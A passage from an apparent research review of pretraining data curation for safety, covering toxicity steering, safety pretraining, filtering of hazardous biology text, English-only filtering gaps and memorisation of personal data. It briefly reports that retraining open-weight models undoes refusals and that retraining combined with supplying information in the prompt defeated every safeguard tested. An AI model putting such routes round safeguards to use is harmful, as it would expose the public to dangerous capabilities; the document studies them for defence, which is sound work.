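They then tried to correct the models. One method, steering, finds the direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activations away from it as the model generates text. Another, preference training, trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and the loss measures how much the correction damages ordinary text prediction.

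| Training text | Correction | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
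| 10% toxic | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Adding toxic text to the pretraining data made the uncorrected model more toxic, but it made the model clearly less toxic after weak steering or preference training. With stronger steering, and at a similar loss, the model trained with toxic text was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts than the model trained without it. Under steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% toxic text and then shrank.

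Li and colleagues explain the result geometrically. A model represents concepts as directions, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap and suppressing one concept disturbs others. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other,

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was highly entangled, and its entanglement fell as the team added examples.

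A model trained on little toxic text may have no distinct representation of toxicity to suppress. The evidence from the larger models is weaker, because simple classifiers that use the models' activations were only about one percentage point better at detecting toxic text when 4chan made up a quarter of the training data.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They scored English web text for safety from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They then gave every model safety training, which reduced harmful answers to nearly zero. Finally, they trained the models on harmless maths problems, which often weakens earlier safety training, and tested them again.

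| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after maths training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of less safe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags that also guide the model's output | 8.4% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model somewhat less safe, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise harmful requests, and perhaps also because the text was less varied. Maini and colleagues produced larger changes by adding rewritten texts that keep the facts but explain the harm. For example, they turned a page about lynching postcards into a conversation between a parent and a child. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also reports that synthetic text in pretraining improved alignment with little loss of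 general abilities, and with no obvious need to filter the rest.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for removing harmful text from pretraining data. Its goal was to keep models from learning specialist biology that could help someone cause harm. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, because users can retrain them to stop refusing requests.

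Their filter has two steps. A program first searches for terms from a list drawn from specialist papers, and keeps the roughly 92% of documents that contain too few of these terms to be flagged. A small classifier can then check the flagged documents. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

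The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the biology test that hides the answer options from the model, and their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filters had removed, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards could withstand.

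The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. A safeguard applied after pretraining helped prevent this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues also tested only factual knowledge, using multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for more dangerous material.

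They suggest that the experiments disagree because some concern precise scientific facts and others concern behaviour, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime. The facts come from a small number of documents, so a model that never sees those documents doesn't learn them. The behaviour needs no special knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost any text, and some examples may help later training to suppress it. They also examined models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtering did not consistently make the models' safety training harder to undo.

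This explanation fits all the results, though nobody has tested both kinds of removal in the same models. For now, it supports strict filtering of narrow, dangerous technical subjects, and lighter filtering of toxic text if the developer will do thorough safety training later. A developer who plans to release a model without that training has more reason to remove toxic text, because the scores measured before safety training are the ones that apply to the released model.

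### Filtering only the English text

These removal experiments all used English corpora, so none tests what happens in a multilingual model if a developer removes harmful English text but leaves the same material in German, Chinese or Russian.

If a dangerous subject were equally common in all languages, a filter that works only on English would leave roughly 40% of the material on it in Apertus's mixture (56% English web text, 38% other languages). The true share is probably lower for specialist science, which researchers publish mostly in English, and may well be higher for abuse or propaganda.

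When answering in English, the model could probably still use much of what an English-only filter missed in other languages, since Shao and colleagues' French-English models seemed to share general knowledge between the two languages even without mixed-language documents. If translations act more like duplicates as models improve, as Kazdan and colleagues found, an English-only filter may become less effective in larger models, which also have the most dangerous knowledge.

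A team could test this fairly simply by training three bilingual models, one on unfiltered text, one with only the English filtered and one with both languages filtered, and questioning each model in both languages. Filtering every language in a real corpus is much harder, since each needs its own term list and a classifier that works in it. Translated corpora such as MultiSynt/MT are easier to filter because a developer can filter the English source once, before translating it.

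### Personal information in repeated text

Repeating text in small languages gives them a larger share of the training data, but it also makes a model more likely to memorise that text. This is a privacy risk when the text contains someone's phone number or medical history. Temperature sampling would repeat a village newspaper in a very small language far more often than a similar paper in English, and its readers could more easily identify the people in it.

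Developers usually protect personal details by replacing them before training. The Apertus team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. Bergmanis and colleagues also replaced phone numbers, credit card numbers and national identity numbers, using invented ones instead of markers. This works for details in a fixed format, but identity numbers differ between countries, so each language needs its own rules. Neither method removes names or descriptions of someone's illness.

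Limiting repetition also helps. Bergmanis and colleagues kept their cap on repetition low partly because they expected the risk of memorisation to rise after three or four passes over the data. In their memorisation test, 51 of the model's 965 continuations overlapped substantially with the original text, but 42 of these were translation pairs, code or mathematics, where some overlap is normal.

A cap on passes over the data doesn't limit how many copies of a text the corpus contains. For example, the Estonian medical document that TildeOpen partly reproduced also appeared in translation in the data for other languages. Names and phone numbers usually stay the same in translation, so a page translated into 36 languages can put the same phone number in the training data 36 times even if no document appears twice.

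Apertus's Goldfish loss has a related weakness. A different line break can change which tokens the loss skips, so the model may train on tokens in a second copy of a passage that were skipped in the first. Of 10,672 planted book passages, the model largely reproduced 22, all from works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays that also appear all over the web in slightly different versions. Bible text makes up much of the data in many small languages, so models may well reproduce it in those languages too. That doesn't harm privacy, but models could memorize a local directory or a list of court cases in the same way if it is copied across several sites.

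Neither team measured whether its model reveals personal information more often in small languages than in large ones. A developer could check by planting invented names and numbers in the training text of several languages, repeating each language's text as often as the training mixture requires, and trying to extract them from the finished model.
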